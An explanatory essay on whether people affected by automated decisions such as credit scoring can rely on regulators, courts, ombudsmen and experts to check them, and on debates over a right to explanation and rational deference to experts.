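# Relying on experts, regulators and courts to check automated decisions

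## What the argument says and what it assumes

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to decide matters about people, or to prepare decisions that an employee or official then approves. Lenders use such systems to score loan applicants, insurers to set premiums, and tax authorities to choose whom to inspect. Most people affected by these decisions cannot tell whether the system works as it should. According to the reliance argument, they do not need to, because regulators, courts and other expert bodies can examine the system for them, much as aviation authorities examine aircraft for passengers who know nothing of aerodynamics. The argument depends on several conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

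When lenders in the United States refuse a loan, they may copy a sample letter published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes one for lenders that use credit scoring. In it, the lender explains that a system gave points to each item of information in the application, based on the repayment histories of large numbers of customers, and that the applicant did not score enough. The letter gives four sample reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit bureau report. The lender has to name the factors it actually used, but it does not have to explain how or why any of them counted against the applicant. If the problem was that she had moved too recently, the lender can just write "length of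 residence".

The applicant can partly check whether this refusal was sound. She has a right to a copy of her credit file, free if she asks within 60 days, and she can dispute anything inaccurate in it. But the refusal may be unsound even if the file is accurate. Occupation may be a poor guide to repayment, or may predict it only because it stands in for sex or ethnic origin. The lender may also have built its scoring system on customers quite unlike her. To check for these problems, someone would need the scoring rules, the data behind them, the results for thousands of other applicants, and the statistical training to interpret them.

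*Explanation < Justification* (Gillis and Simons, 2019) lists questions that a regulator might ask a company in this position: what outcome it chose to predict, how it selected and labelled the data, which features it included or left out, how its staff and the model interact, and why it made each choice. An applicant who sent the lender these questions would probably get no answer. The federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance with credit discrimination law has a better chance of getting one, and the sample letter ends with that agency's name and address.

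### The argument and its six conditions

The reliance argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. Judging whether a complex automated decision is sound takes skill that few people have, and information that the people it affects do not hold.
2. Specialised bodies have that skill, or can hire it, and the law gives them powers to obtain the information.
3. People may therefore leave the judging of such decisions to those bodies.

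A checking body here is any regulator, court, tribunal, ombudsman, public inquiry or independent evaluator that examines a system on behalf of others. De Laat (2017) makes a version of the argument in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*. He concludes that oversight bodies should see everything and call such systems to account "in our stead", because full publicity would endanger privacy, help people game the system and expose trade secrets.

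The argument has a gap between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is about what checking bodies can do, but relying on them is safe only if they actually do it and their work has an effect. A regulator with excellent staff and broad powers does not help the loan applicant if it never examines her lender. The argument needs six conditions to close this gap.

- Competence means that the checking body can understand the system, or can hire people who do. It fails when a regulator accepts a software supplier's accuracy figure because nobody in the office could rerun the test.
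- Access means that the body can obtain the code, data, records and witnesses it needs. It fails when a lender hands over its scoring rules but the firm that devised them will not release the data.
- Independence means that the body's verdict does not depend on the party under examination. An auditor who softens a finding to keep a client has lost it.
- The trigger is whatever makes the check happen, such as a complaint, an accident or a scheduled audit. There is none when applicants never learn that they have anything to complain about and no audit is due.
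- Remedy means that a finding of error leads to correction for the people affected. It fails when a regulator fines the lender and nobody reopens the refused applications.
- Grounds for trust are reasons, short of expertise, for a person to think the body reliable. They are missing when an applicant reads that some institute has approved the lender's model and can find out neither what the institute examined nor who paid it.

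Even when a regulator has the legal power to check a decision, whether it does so can depend on someone filing a complaint. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher who defends a moral right to explanation, describes the case of Kyle Behm, who in 2012 and 2013 applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. Every application involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of hiring discrimination with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal body that enforces the law against discrimination at work. Vredenburgh thinks that most applicants with the same evidence but without a father like his would not have filed a complaint.

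Remedy is different from punishment. Under the definition that Gillis and Simons adopt, one party is accountable to another when it must justify its conduct to them and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. A lender could therefore be fully accountable to its regulator, and pay a heavy fine, while the applicant still doesn't get her loan.

Competence, access, independence, trigger and remedy all have to hold in the same case. If, for illustration, each held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 59 per cent of cases. Real failures probably cluster, because a body short of money tends to lack both specialists and scheduled audits. With the same individual rates, clustering would raise the combined figure somewhat, but it would still be lower than readers might expect from the separate figures.

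Grounds for trust do not belong in that multiplication, because an applicant can lack reason to trust a check that went well or be fully confident in one that went badly. The political theorist Craig Borowiak, whom Gillis and Simons quote, warns that institutions of accountability can create "veils of legitimacy that mask abuses".

### What each kind of body can compel and order

Regulators usually have the broadest powers to investigate. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, every member state has an authority that can audit an organisation, order it to supply information, and access its premises and data. According to Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR*, the authority can then issue warnings and fines, order the organisation to comply, or ban it from processing the data, and the organisation can challenge all this in court.

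Britain has recently gone further by giving the Information Commissioner, its data protection regulator, two new powers. According to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*, the Commissioner can make an organisation commission and pay for a report to assist an investigation, and can require a person to attend an interview. The new investigatory powers took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner*.

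A regulator can also act without waiting for a victim. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, conducts audits under an annual plan based on risk. Its other investigations can start from complaints, press reports or its own initiative (EDPS, 2021). A data protection authority generally cannot award damages, so a person who wants compensation under the GDPR has to get it from the organisation, if necessary by suing.

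A court, by contrast, waits for someone to bring a case. It can then summon witnesses, question them under oath and punish people who defy its orders. It seldom tests a system itself, relying instead on experts whom the parties call or the court appoints. At the end of the case, it can award damages, forbid a practice, or strike down an unlawful decision by a public authority. When reviewing an authority's decision, the judge normally rules on whether the authority acted lawfully and leaves any new decision to the authority.

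Courts get technical evidence mainly through disclosure, which compels a party to hand over relevant documents and data. In the United States this is called discovery, and it also includes written questions and sworn interviews before trial. In an ordinary civil claim in England, standard disclosure covers documents that damage a party's own case as well as those that help it. A lender facing a discrimination claim might therefore have to hand over the results of an internal test in which its scoring system did badly. In criminal cases, the prosecution must disclose material that might undermine its case or assist the defence.

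Disclosure has practical weaknesses. The party that holds the documents normally searches them, so the other side depends on its diligence and honesty. Lawyers' advice is exempt, and judges may refuse requests that are out of proportion to the dispute. A claimant who does not know an error log exists will also find it hard to ask for it.

Tribunals are court-like panels for one type of dispute, such as tax, employment or welfare benefits. Their procedure is simpler than a court's, and some include members who are not lawyers, such as a doctor in a disability case. In many appeals, a tribunal can replace the official's decision with its own, so a successful claimant gets the benefit without having to apply again. But the ruling often settles only that claimant's case, and the agency may keep using the same faulty method on everyone else until a higher court rules on the point.

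An ombudsman investigates complaints free of charge, but not every ombudsman can order a remedy. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman can demand documents and witnesses much as the High Court can, yet can only recommend a remedy. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which deals with complaints against lenders and other financial firms, can make an award that binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Governments set up public inquiries after a scandal or disaster. A British statutory inquiry can compel evidence on a scale that few claimants could afford, but it has no power to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

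Private auditors cannot compel a company to do anything on their own authority. They see only what their contract with the client allows, and their strongest measure is to refuse a certificate or report a fault, which might not become public. An auditor with no contract can still test a system from outside by feeding in different inputs and comparing the results. De Laat describes this as labour-intensive and says it yields only limited information about the algorithm. Auditors are more effective when a regulator's powers back them, as when the Information Commissioner orders a company to commission a report.

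### Three claims that the argument can blur

People who appeal to expert oversight may mean that individuals cannot judge complex automated decisions, that they don't need to, or that decision-makers have no duty to give them information they could use to do so.

The factual claim that individuals cannot judge automated decisions is only partly true. The loan applicant can see at once that a debt on her credit file belongs to somebody else. When she cannot judge a decision, the main reason is often that she lacks information, not skill. A statistics professor who received the same letter could not judge it either, because it contains only a few short phrases and no data about other applicants. Gillis and Simons point out that many worries about bias and discrimination require an analysis of decisions in aggregate, which an explanation of one person's result cannot provide.

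Whether individuals need to judge automated decisions themselves depends on how the work of checking is divided, and so on the six conditions. The fact that they can't judge a decision doesn't settle whether they need to. If nobody outside the lender can assess the scoring system and the regulator never looks at it, the applicant has no one to rely on and is unprotected.

The claim that people are owed nothing is about duties, and it does not follow even if all six conditions hold. A patient who trusts her surgeon completely may still ask for her medical notes. De Laat would deny the general public full access to data and models, but holds that anyone affected by a decision should be entitled to a full explanation of it. Similarly, the GDPR gives regulators powers and also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Tech Policy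 Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* discusses this entitlement alongside a right in the EU's AI Act to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision.

The EU's new consumer credit directive will give loan applicants a more specific right. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, consumers can ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated means to assess their creditworthiness. This includes a comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ* (2023).

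An explanation of this kind might tell the applicant that she has something to complain about, even though it would not make her an expert on credit scoring. It could therefore prompt the complaint that the checking body needs in order to act. In her conclusion, Vredenburgh says that an appeals process is inert if people do not know whether they should appeal.

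## Whether people still need an explanation of their own

An explanation can alert the person affected to an error, but an audit can also catch the error without her knowing. If regulators and courts reliably caught errors by themselves, a refused loan applicant might have little use for an explanation. Some writers on automated decisions accept this, at least in part, and would send the detailed information to expert bodies. Others, including Vredenburgh, argue that people need explanations even when capable experts can help them.

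### Why the detailed information should go to expert bodies

De Laat writes about machine learning, in which a computer derives a decision rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. He starts by assuming that everything about such a system should be public, including the data, the model and the way staff use its results. He then weighs four objections.

One objection to disclosing the records behind a credit model is that they hold sensitive details about many borrowers, and anyone who obtained them could sell them on. De Laat would release such data only to oversight bodies that ask for it, although each person could still inspect their own entries.

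Publication could also help people game the system. A tax evader who learns that large donations to charity attract inspections can stop donating and keep evading tax. De Laat contrasts this with websites that rank hotels. An owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms, which is what guests want. Gaming is a problem for predictive models because they rely on indirect signs, such as donations, that people can change without changing what the model is meant to predict.

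Companies object that publication would take away their lead over competitors. The objection affects public bodies too, because tax and border agencies buy software or contract the work out. De Laat points out that open-source software firms have prospered without secrecy, but he doubts that many companies will follow them. His compromise is to let oversight boards inspect the models under a duty of secrecy.

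The remaining objection is that publication would achieve little because nobody could interpret the model. A single decision tree, a branching series of questions, is easy to follow. More accurate methods may combine the votes of several hundred trees, so no single tree accounts for the result. But this is as much a problem for a regulator as for the public. A regulator could measure how often the model was wrong without being able to say why it had rejected a particular applicant. De Laat therefore wants developers to favour models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

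De Laat's first three objections are to disclosing everything to everyone. They are much weaker against telling one applicant why the lender refused her. He acknowledges that the explanation might help her game the system, but only to a very limited extent.

Gillis and Simons also favour disclosure to regulators, but for a different reason. They think explanations of models usually answer the wrong question. They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a wheel came off her car. The investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel hub and the molecular structure of the polymer that broke on the side of the car. The report may be true, but she wants the manufacturer to justify why the wheel came off a month after it serviced the car.

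In another of their examples, Facebook gives users a tool that shows how their News Feed would change if their sex or location were different. A user might work out that he sees certain posts because he is a man from Wisconsin who likes cats. He would still not know why Facebook chose engagement as a main measure for deciding what to show people, and he might wrongly feel that the company had answered him.

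Gillis and Simons would therefore have regulators question the institution's choices. A regulator would ask about the predicted outcome, the data and the features, as well as what goals the decision procedure serves and which company policies constrain it. It would also ask whether the company considered the effect of using other training data, and how the interaction between staff and the model changes overall results. The company could support its answers with figures where relevant.

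In the United States, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 required mortgage lenders to disclose applications and their outcomes. According to Gillis and Simons, this made it easier to win discrimination claims, because claimants could compare decisions in aggregate. The example supports their point about individual explanations, but it also shows that aggregate data can help people other than regulators.

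Gillis and Simons' case for regulators is weaker on whether regulators are able to do the job. They say that public bodies have the technical knowledge, skills and time that individuals lack, but *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) described Europe's data protection authorities as badly underfunded bodies of civil servants and lawyers who rarely had much technical understanding. Gillis and Simons specify "well-resourced" regulators, so they describe what governments should build but do not show that people can already rely on it.

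### The case that there is no general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider rights to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They also consider a right grounded in public reason, the idea that those who exercise political power must justify it in terms that citizens could accept. They conclude that such a right is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it.

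The loan applicant's case illustrates each of these verdicts. An explanation might be superfluous if an independent reviewer reconsidered every refusal from scratch, since the reviewer would find errors whether or not the applicant suspected any. It might be impossible to obtain if the lender combined hundreds of decision trees and no short account of them was accurate. And if the applicant feared sex discrimination, an audit of all the lender's decisions would be a better test than a letter explaining hers. But the audit is better only if someone carries it out, so this part of the argument depends on the same conditions as the reliance argument.

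Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of a right to an explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable decisions in other areas of social and natural science policy. One possible comparison is with medicine, where regulators approve some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to insist on an explanation for an accurate credit model's decisions.

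There are two replies to this. First, a patient can usually decline a drug, but someone who needs a loan can't avoid credit scoring if every lender uses it. Second, Vredenburgh's argument covers any institution with enough power over people, including an ordinary bureaucracy with obscure rules, and not just automated systems.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to secure an important good, as when nothing else would catch an unjustified decision about one person. They consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But it is hard to know how rare they are. If only an explanation would reveal an error and nobody gives one, the error will not appear in audit results, complaint files or court records. A small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare, though it doesn't show that they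 are common either.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. To justify such a limit, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable.

Vredenburgh is concerned with people's interest in informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests and values to those who make the rules. They also need to be able to plan by the rules, for example by taking the courses a job requires, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards. These abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions, public or private, that people can't realistically avoid. Her example of someone who lacks them is Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who can't contest a charge that nobody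 will tell him or avoid punishment by obeying rules he doesn't know.

The argument for relying on experts, regulators and courts is mainly about correcting mistakes. Even if a regulator found and reversed every wrongful loan refusal, an applicant who was rightly refused would still not know what to change before applying again, and nobody would have asked her whether the rules were reasonable. These bodies can solve part of this problem by publishing guidance, but guidance on how to qualify is a kind of explanation.

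Vredenburgh argues that people need a causal explanation to plan, and a normative explanation to contest a decision or comment on a rule. A causal explanation tells them what generally produces the outcome that the rules reward. A borrower, for example, might need to know which behaviour makes people more likely to repay, and which debt ratio the lender's scoring system favours. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate.

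She illustrates the second need with the US Federal Communications Commission, which asked the public in 2017 to comment on repealing its net neutrality rules. If the Commission had asked only whether internet providers should treat all transmissions equally, many people would not have known what the question meant or which considerations were relevant. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) similarly argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works.

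A critic could reply that people only need evidence that something has gone wrong, which is easier for decision-makers to provide. Kyle Behm never received an explanation, yet his "red" score on the personality test was enough for a complaint. Vredenburgh answers that it was enough because his father, a lawyer, could see what it might mean. She also gives the example of an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. The applicant probably doesn't know that employers use such scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether they are a good one.

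The Behm case supports Vredenburgh's claim that bare evidence is not enough, but an explanation might not have been enough either. If the employers had told Behm that the test measured traits they considered important in service jobs, he would have had something to dispute, but he might still have needed someone to tell him that using the test could amount to unlawful discrimination. He differed from other applicants in having access to an expert who was on his side.

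### Free experts and advocates

Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion by considering a dilemma. To be useful, an explanation has to be both true and intelligible. A simple explanation may leave out the factors that matter, while a detailed one will be usable only by experts and people who can afford to hire them. Decision-makers could try to tailor explanations to each person, but she thinks this would cost too much, because they would have to collect extensive data about individuals and document every decision in minute detail.

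Tailoring an explanation to the recipient would also have drawbacks for her. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that pick out a few factors behind a decision. To know which factors would be useful to a person, the decision-maker has to intrude further into her life. If it discloses only some of these factors, it has power over her because it chooses what to leave out.

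Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules at a high level, without accounting for every step of the computation. When a model is too complex for this, developers can build a simpler one with explicit rules and test whether it gives the same results on new cases. She thinks a general description is often enough to expose mistakes, and cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose method campaigners publicised.

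The other part is to give people free experts and advocates. Vredenburgh gives the example of Indiana, which ran a pilot programme to automate decisions on welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and, according to a state senator, no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. A caseworker can explain such a notice and help the claimant contest it. An advocate who sees many people can also notice patterns. If many applicants like Behm reported that they could not get work, the advocate could compare their accounts and identify a problem that none of them could have seen alone.

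Vredenburgh therefore partly supports the reliance argument. She says it is neither realistic nor desirable to expect people to use explanations without support in every institution that affects them, because they have other plans and interests. The advocates she proposes would also collect information across cases, which is one of the main reasons Gillis and Simons give for preferring regulators.

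She disagrees with supporters of pure reliance about who decides what to do. A regulator acts for the public, and may drop an investigation or settle it on terms that an applicant dislikes. An advocate helps the applicant decide for herself whether to appeal. The applicant also keeps her claim to an explanation, so she has some idea of what the advocate is arguing about.

Free advocates would have to meet most of the conditions that apply to checking bodies. A caseworker on the welfare agency's payroll may lack the independence to challenge it. An advocate who sees only her own clients doesn't know how the agency treated people who never asked for help, so she may mistake a run of unlucky cases for a pattern. Vredenburgh argues that the cost is tolerable because much of what an advocate needs to know concerns the institution, not the individual decision. She does not estimate how many advocates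 a country would need.

Some systems may be so complex that any simple account of them is inaccurate. Vredenburgh's answer depends on what is at stake. When a decision could seriously harm people or deny them an entitlement, she would rule out a procedure that gave them no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. When a decision distributes benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations, and the free expert could be an AI system that answers questions. She holds that the right to an explanation does not apply when the stakes are low.

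### Whether better explanations mean worse decisions

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) accept that informed self-advocacy matters but deny that it can support a general right to explanation by itself. They argue that for people to use an explanation in this way, it must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone independent can check it. In their view, both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker cannot set the right criteria in advance and has to discover them. They conclude that demanding full explanations would make such decisions systematically worse.

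Choosing the head of a research laboratory might be a decision of this kind. A hiring committee may discover what it values most only when it compares the candidates. If it had to set its criteria beforehand and apply them in a way anyone could check, it might reject the best person because her strengths were not on the list. Cordasco and Véliz think that this conflict arises in human decisions and that one with a similar structure arises in AI systems.

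The argument does not cover every automated decision. A welfare agency that applies an income limit set by law already has its criteria, so it can state them without making its decisions less accurate. Credit scoring is harder to classify. The lender knows from the start that it wants to predict repayment, but it uses a model to find which facts about an applicant predict it.

The disagreement with Vredenburgh is also narrower than it first appears. She asks for high-level rules, not a full account of each decision, and says the Behm case does not show that employers owe explanations for most of their decisions. She also accepts that complex, accurate algorithms can help distribute benefits fairly. Cordasco and Véliz allow that legality, fairness or trust can sometimes justify a full explanation. The dispute is therefore mostly about decisions that are both open-ended and important enough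 for her right to apply. How much accuracy an explainable procedure would lose in those cases is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by use.

The person who receives an explanation does not have to verify it herself. A regulator with access to a lender's model could test whether the reasons in its refusal letters match the factors that lowered applicants' scores. Such expert oversight would make individual explanations more useful, but it would not remove any conflict between explanation and accuracy.

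An earlier defence of the right also rests on trust. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge reject the view that informed consent is a single, completed transaction. They find this view especially inadequate when companies use personal data for secondary purposes. On an approach like theirs, a company may owe a customer an explanation even if a regulator has confirmed that its decision was correct.

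Others appeal to legitimacy. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), observes that a layperson may not understand an explanation that satisfies an expert, so whether an explanation is adequate depends on why it matters and who is owed it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) interprets his work as requiring reasons that let a reasonable person determine whether she is governed legitimately. It also cites research showing that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when authorities give intelligible explanations. It argues that without such reasons, even accurate outcomes seem arbitrary.

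These arguments are harder for supporters of reliance to answer, because even catching every error would not address them. But people's willingness to accept a decision is a poor measure of whether it is sound. A fluent explanation could persuade someone to accept a refusal that she ought to contest, and Vredenburgh herself warns that simple models can create an illusion of understanding.

### Whether reliance gives experts too much power

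Zeynep Pamuk, a scholar at the University of Oxford, argues in *Beyond Transparency* that common ways of explaining algorithms can leave people more dependent on those who run or interpret them. Pamuk first considers counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have to change to get a different result. An immigration service might tell an applicant that she needs more money in the bank. This helps her get what she wants, but she has to take the advice on authority because she learns nothing about the reasoning behind it.

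Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses such explanations. Parents might receive automated advice to move house or seek mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. They would have little choice but to try, even if the advice made no sense to them. The explanation would give them more power to keep the child, but it would also give the state more power over how they live.

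Disclosing the technical details of a model creates a different kind of dependence, because most people cannot interpret them and need experts to select, translate and simplify them. According to Pamuk, governments often hire these experts from private AI developers, sometimes the same firms that designed the system. The experts end up judging what counts as bias or fairness, and they could mislead the public by giving partial information. Existing arrangements for holding officials to account often do not cover these experts.

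Privacy seals offer some evidence that this worry is realistic. Under a former agreement between the European Union and the United States, American companies could receive European personal data if they joined a scheme that vouched for their privacy standards. Edwards and Veale cite research from 2000 showing that TrustE, one of the largest of these schemes, had long overlooked members' major data breaches or imposed only weak sanctions. They blame the schemes' reliance on fees from members, who can leave for a more lenient scheme if they face harsh punishment.

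The objection applies less to courts, which hear both sides, give reasons and are subject to appeal. Regulators fall in between, because they have legal duties to the public but may have to buy advice from the industry they supervise if they lack technical staff. Gillis and Simons acknowledge that bodies such as central banks and financial regulators can hold institutions to account without being democratic, but set the problem aside.

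Pamuk concludes that transparency needs other mechanisms to keep the experts in check, not that it is undesirable. She wants governments to justify whole systems to the public by explaining why they set a system up, what they designed it to optimise, how well it does so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Much of this resembles what Gillis and Simons would have companies tell a regulator, but Pamuk would have officials answer to citizens.

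Citizens could debate many of these matters without understanding the model. For example, they could argue about how many families a child protection agency should investigate needlessly to miss fewer cases of abuse. But they would need to know whether the government's figures were true, and someone with access to the records would have to check. Public justification therefore still needs checking bodies to establish the facts, even if it gives them less say over the values.

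Courts may also come to use systems that judges can't explain. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) discusses concerns that opaque AI tools in courtrooms could make it harder for people to contest decisions. If a judge used such a tool to assess a complaint about a credit model, the applicant would rely on one system she can't examine to check another.

### Letting representative bodies act for individuals

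Edwards and Veale propose another way to spare people the work of challenging decisions. They note that even requesting one's own personal data takes so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders do it effectively. Few people would pursue an explanation and then a legal challenge. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right on paper makes a problem seem solved while people are no better off.

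Edwards and Veale would make more use of representative bodies, such as charities and consumer groups. The GDPR requires member states to let a person authorise such a body to complain, go to court and receive compensation on her behalf. The body then does the legal work, but she still has to notice that something is wrong and find a body willing to help. Edwards and Veale also foresee that compensation could attract firms that hunt for claims, as happened in Britain over wrongly sold payment protection insurance.

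Member states may go further and let representative bodies act without authorisation from anyone affected, but they don't have to. A consumer group could then monitor an industry and challenge a lender even if none of its applicants suspected they had been wronged. In 2018, Edwards and Veale expected Germany to allow this, while the British government had agreed only to review the idea. Britain already let certain organisations bring "super-complaints" to regulators on behalf of groups of consumers.

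To show that a system discriminates, representative bodies would still need access to its training data, inputs, outputs and model, and they would have trouble getting it. Edwards and Veale found that courts were reluctant to order the release even of source code, the text of a computer program. As of 2018, Edwards and Veale knew of no reported case in which a British court had ordered a party to disclose the source code of a decision support system.

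A 1993 case concerned compensation for land that a Scottish council had bought compulsorily. The tribunal was troubled by a figure from a computer system because it had little evidence of how the system had calculated it. The tribunal seems to have preferred to keep the figure from influencing the result rather than ask for that evidence. That may have been enough to settle the dispute, but nobody found out whether the system was wrong about other people's land.

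Edwards and Veale suspect that judges will remain cautious until they feel able to understand such material. Judges may also worry about exposing trade secrets and personal data, since court documents are usually public. Edwards and Veale suggest placing models and data in secure facilities like those of national statistics offices, where outside analysts can study sensitive records on computers that usually have no network connection.

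## How a non-expert can tell which experts to rely on

When a regulator, judge or outside analyst examines an automated system, the people the system affects have to decide whether to believe the verdict. They usually can't repeat the examination themselves. Socrates raises this problem in Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, where he wonders whether someone can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

### Why it can be rational to defer

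In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) lists some of the many things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Collecting it for some of them would also take training or a talent for mathematics that he lacks.

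Hardwig argues that a person can have good reasons for a belief without having evidence that it is true. Suppose a cancer researcher tells a layperson that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. The layperson has never seen the studies and might not understand them, but if she has good reasons to think the researcher has done the necessary work, she has good reasons to believe him. Hardwig thinks anyone who denies this must accept the paradox that people become less rational as their society learns more, because each of them can check a smaller share of what it knows.

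He also holds that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on settling every question independently would hold crude and untested beliefs. A layperson can raise objections, and one may even be decisive, but only people with the expert's training can judge whether it is. If they reject it, she may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her.

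Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer when she has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying, unwilling to admit a mistake or covering for colleagues. Such charges matter more when they come from her than from another expert, because another expert could test the argument itself. When the experts disagree and she cannot rank them, Hardwig advises her to suspend judgement. If she has to form a belief anyway, she should recognise that she has no rational basis for it.

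Experts also have to rely on other experts. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors that reported an experiment on short-lived particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require.

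Hardwig adds that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence. A loan applicant may trust a regulator that trusts an auditor who trusts the lender's own accuracy figures. If nobody outside the lender has tested the scoring system, approval from the regulator and the auditor gives the applicant no more reason to trust it than the lender's figures do.

### Choosing between two experts

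Deferring to experts only helps people who can identify a real expert. Hardwig admits that a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks. To confirm a suspicion that her doctor is incompetent, she would generally have to know what doctors know. She could ask other doctors, but then she would be relying on them. Hardwig says that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than her own, but this is little help if the person she picks is not an expert at all.

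Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes passages like these to mean that Hardwig regards a layperson's trust as blind, but Goldman thinks it need not be. He defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions about it. Someone can have a reputation for expertise without being an expert in this sense. Goldman asks how a layperson could justifiably trust one supposed expert over another when the two disagree, and he considers five sources of evidence.

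Suppose someone who was refused a loan reads two reports on the lender's scoring system. A statistician working for a consumer group concludes that the system treats women unfairly, and a statistician working for the lender concludes that it does not.

### The arguments the experts give

To judge the reports directly, the applicant would have to know whether the statisticians' premises are true and how well they support the conclusions. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if others can tell too. Much of any expert's argument is esoteric. The applicant can check whether the lender asks for her occupation, but she can't tell whether a statistical correction was appropriate.

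The applicant may still learn something from how the two experts respond to each other. If the consumer group's statistician answers every point against him, while the lender's never answers any of his, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the consumer group's statistician knows more. She can notice that one side isn't answering without having to assess the other's answers. But she needs to see the experts reply to each other, and two separate reports may not include any replies.

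An expert's manner can mislead a non-expert. An expert who replies quickly and smoothly may have thought about the problem for years, or his lawyers may have coached him. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems.

A clear explanation can make a subject seem easier to judge than it is. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues (2017) had laypeople read real articles about science, some written for the public and some for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants regulators to publish plain summaries, because a reader who finds a summary easy to follow may think she has checked the finding when she has only understood it.

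### How much a second opinion adds

The applicant could also ask what other statisticians think. Goldman shows that whether ten experts are better than one depends on how they came to agree.

The following figures are an illustration, not Goldman's own. Suppose the applicant initially gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the scoring system is unfair. An expert examines it. If the claim is true, the expert will say "yes" with probability 0.8, and if it is false, with probability 0.2. The expert says "yes". By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim in the light of new evidence, her belief should now be:

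(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation is easier with odds. She started at 1 to 1. The expert's "yes" is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 4 to 1. If a second expert with the same reliability examines the system independently and also says "yes", the odds quadruple again to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

Now suppose that the second expert repeats whatever the first one says. Once the first has said "yes", the second will say "yes" whether or not the claim is true, so the second answer multiplies the odds by one and the applicant's belief should stay at 0.8. It should also stay there if a hundred experts repeat the first one's answer in this way.

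The follower doesn't have to be completely slavish for this to hold. Goldman points out that someone who goes along with the first expert only 80 or 40 per cent of the time still adds nothing, so long as that percentage is the same when the first expert is wrong as when he is right. For the second opinion to count, the following must be true:

P(second says yes | first says yes, claim true) > P(second says yes | first says yes, claim false)

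Most real experts probably fall in between. If the second expert copied the first half the time and judged independently the other half, the two probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.6. The odds would rise from 4:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 0.86.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If one expert and ten faithful followers say "yes", and two independent experts say "no", the applicant's belief in "yes" should fall to 0.2.

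A second expert can be independent in this sense without starting from scratch. Goldman allows that she might listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections he missed and agree only after answering them. She only needs to have had some chance of catching his mistakes. It is hard for a layperson to tell whether she did, because experts in the same field often share teachers, methods and data.

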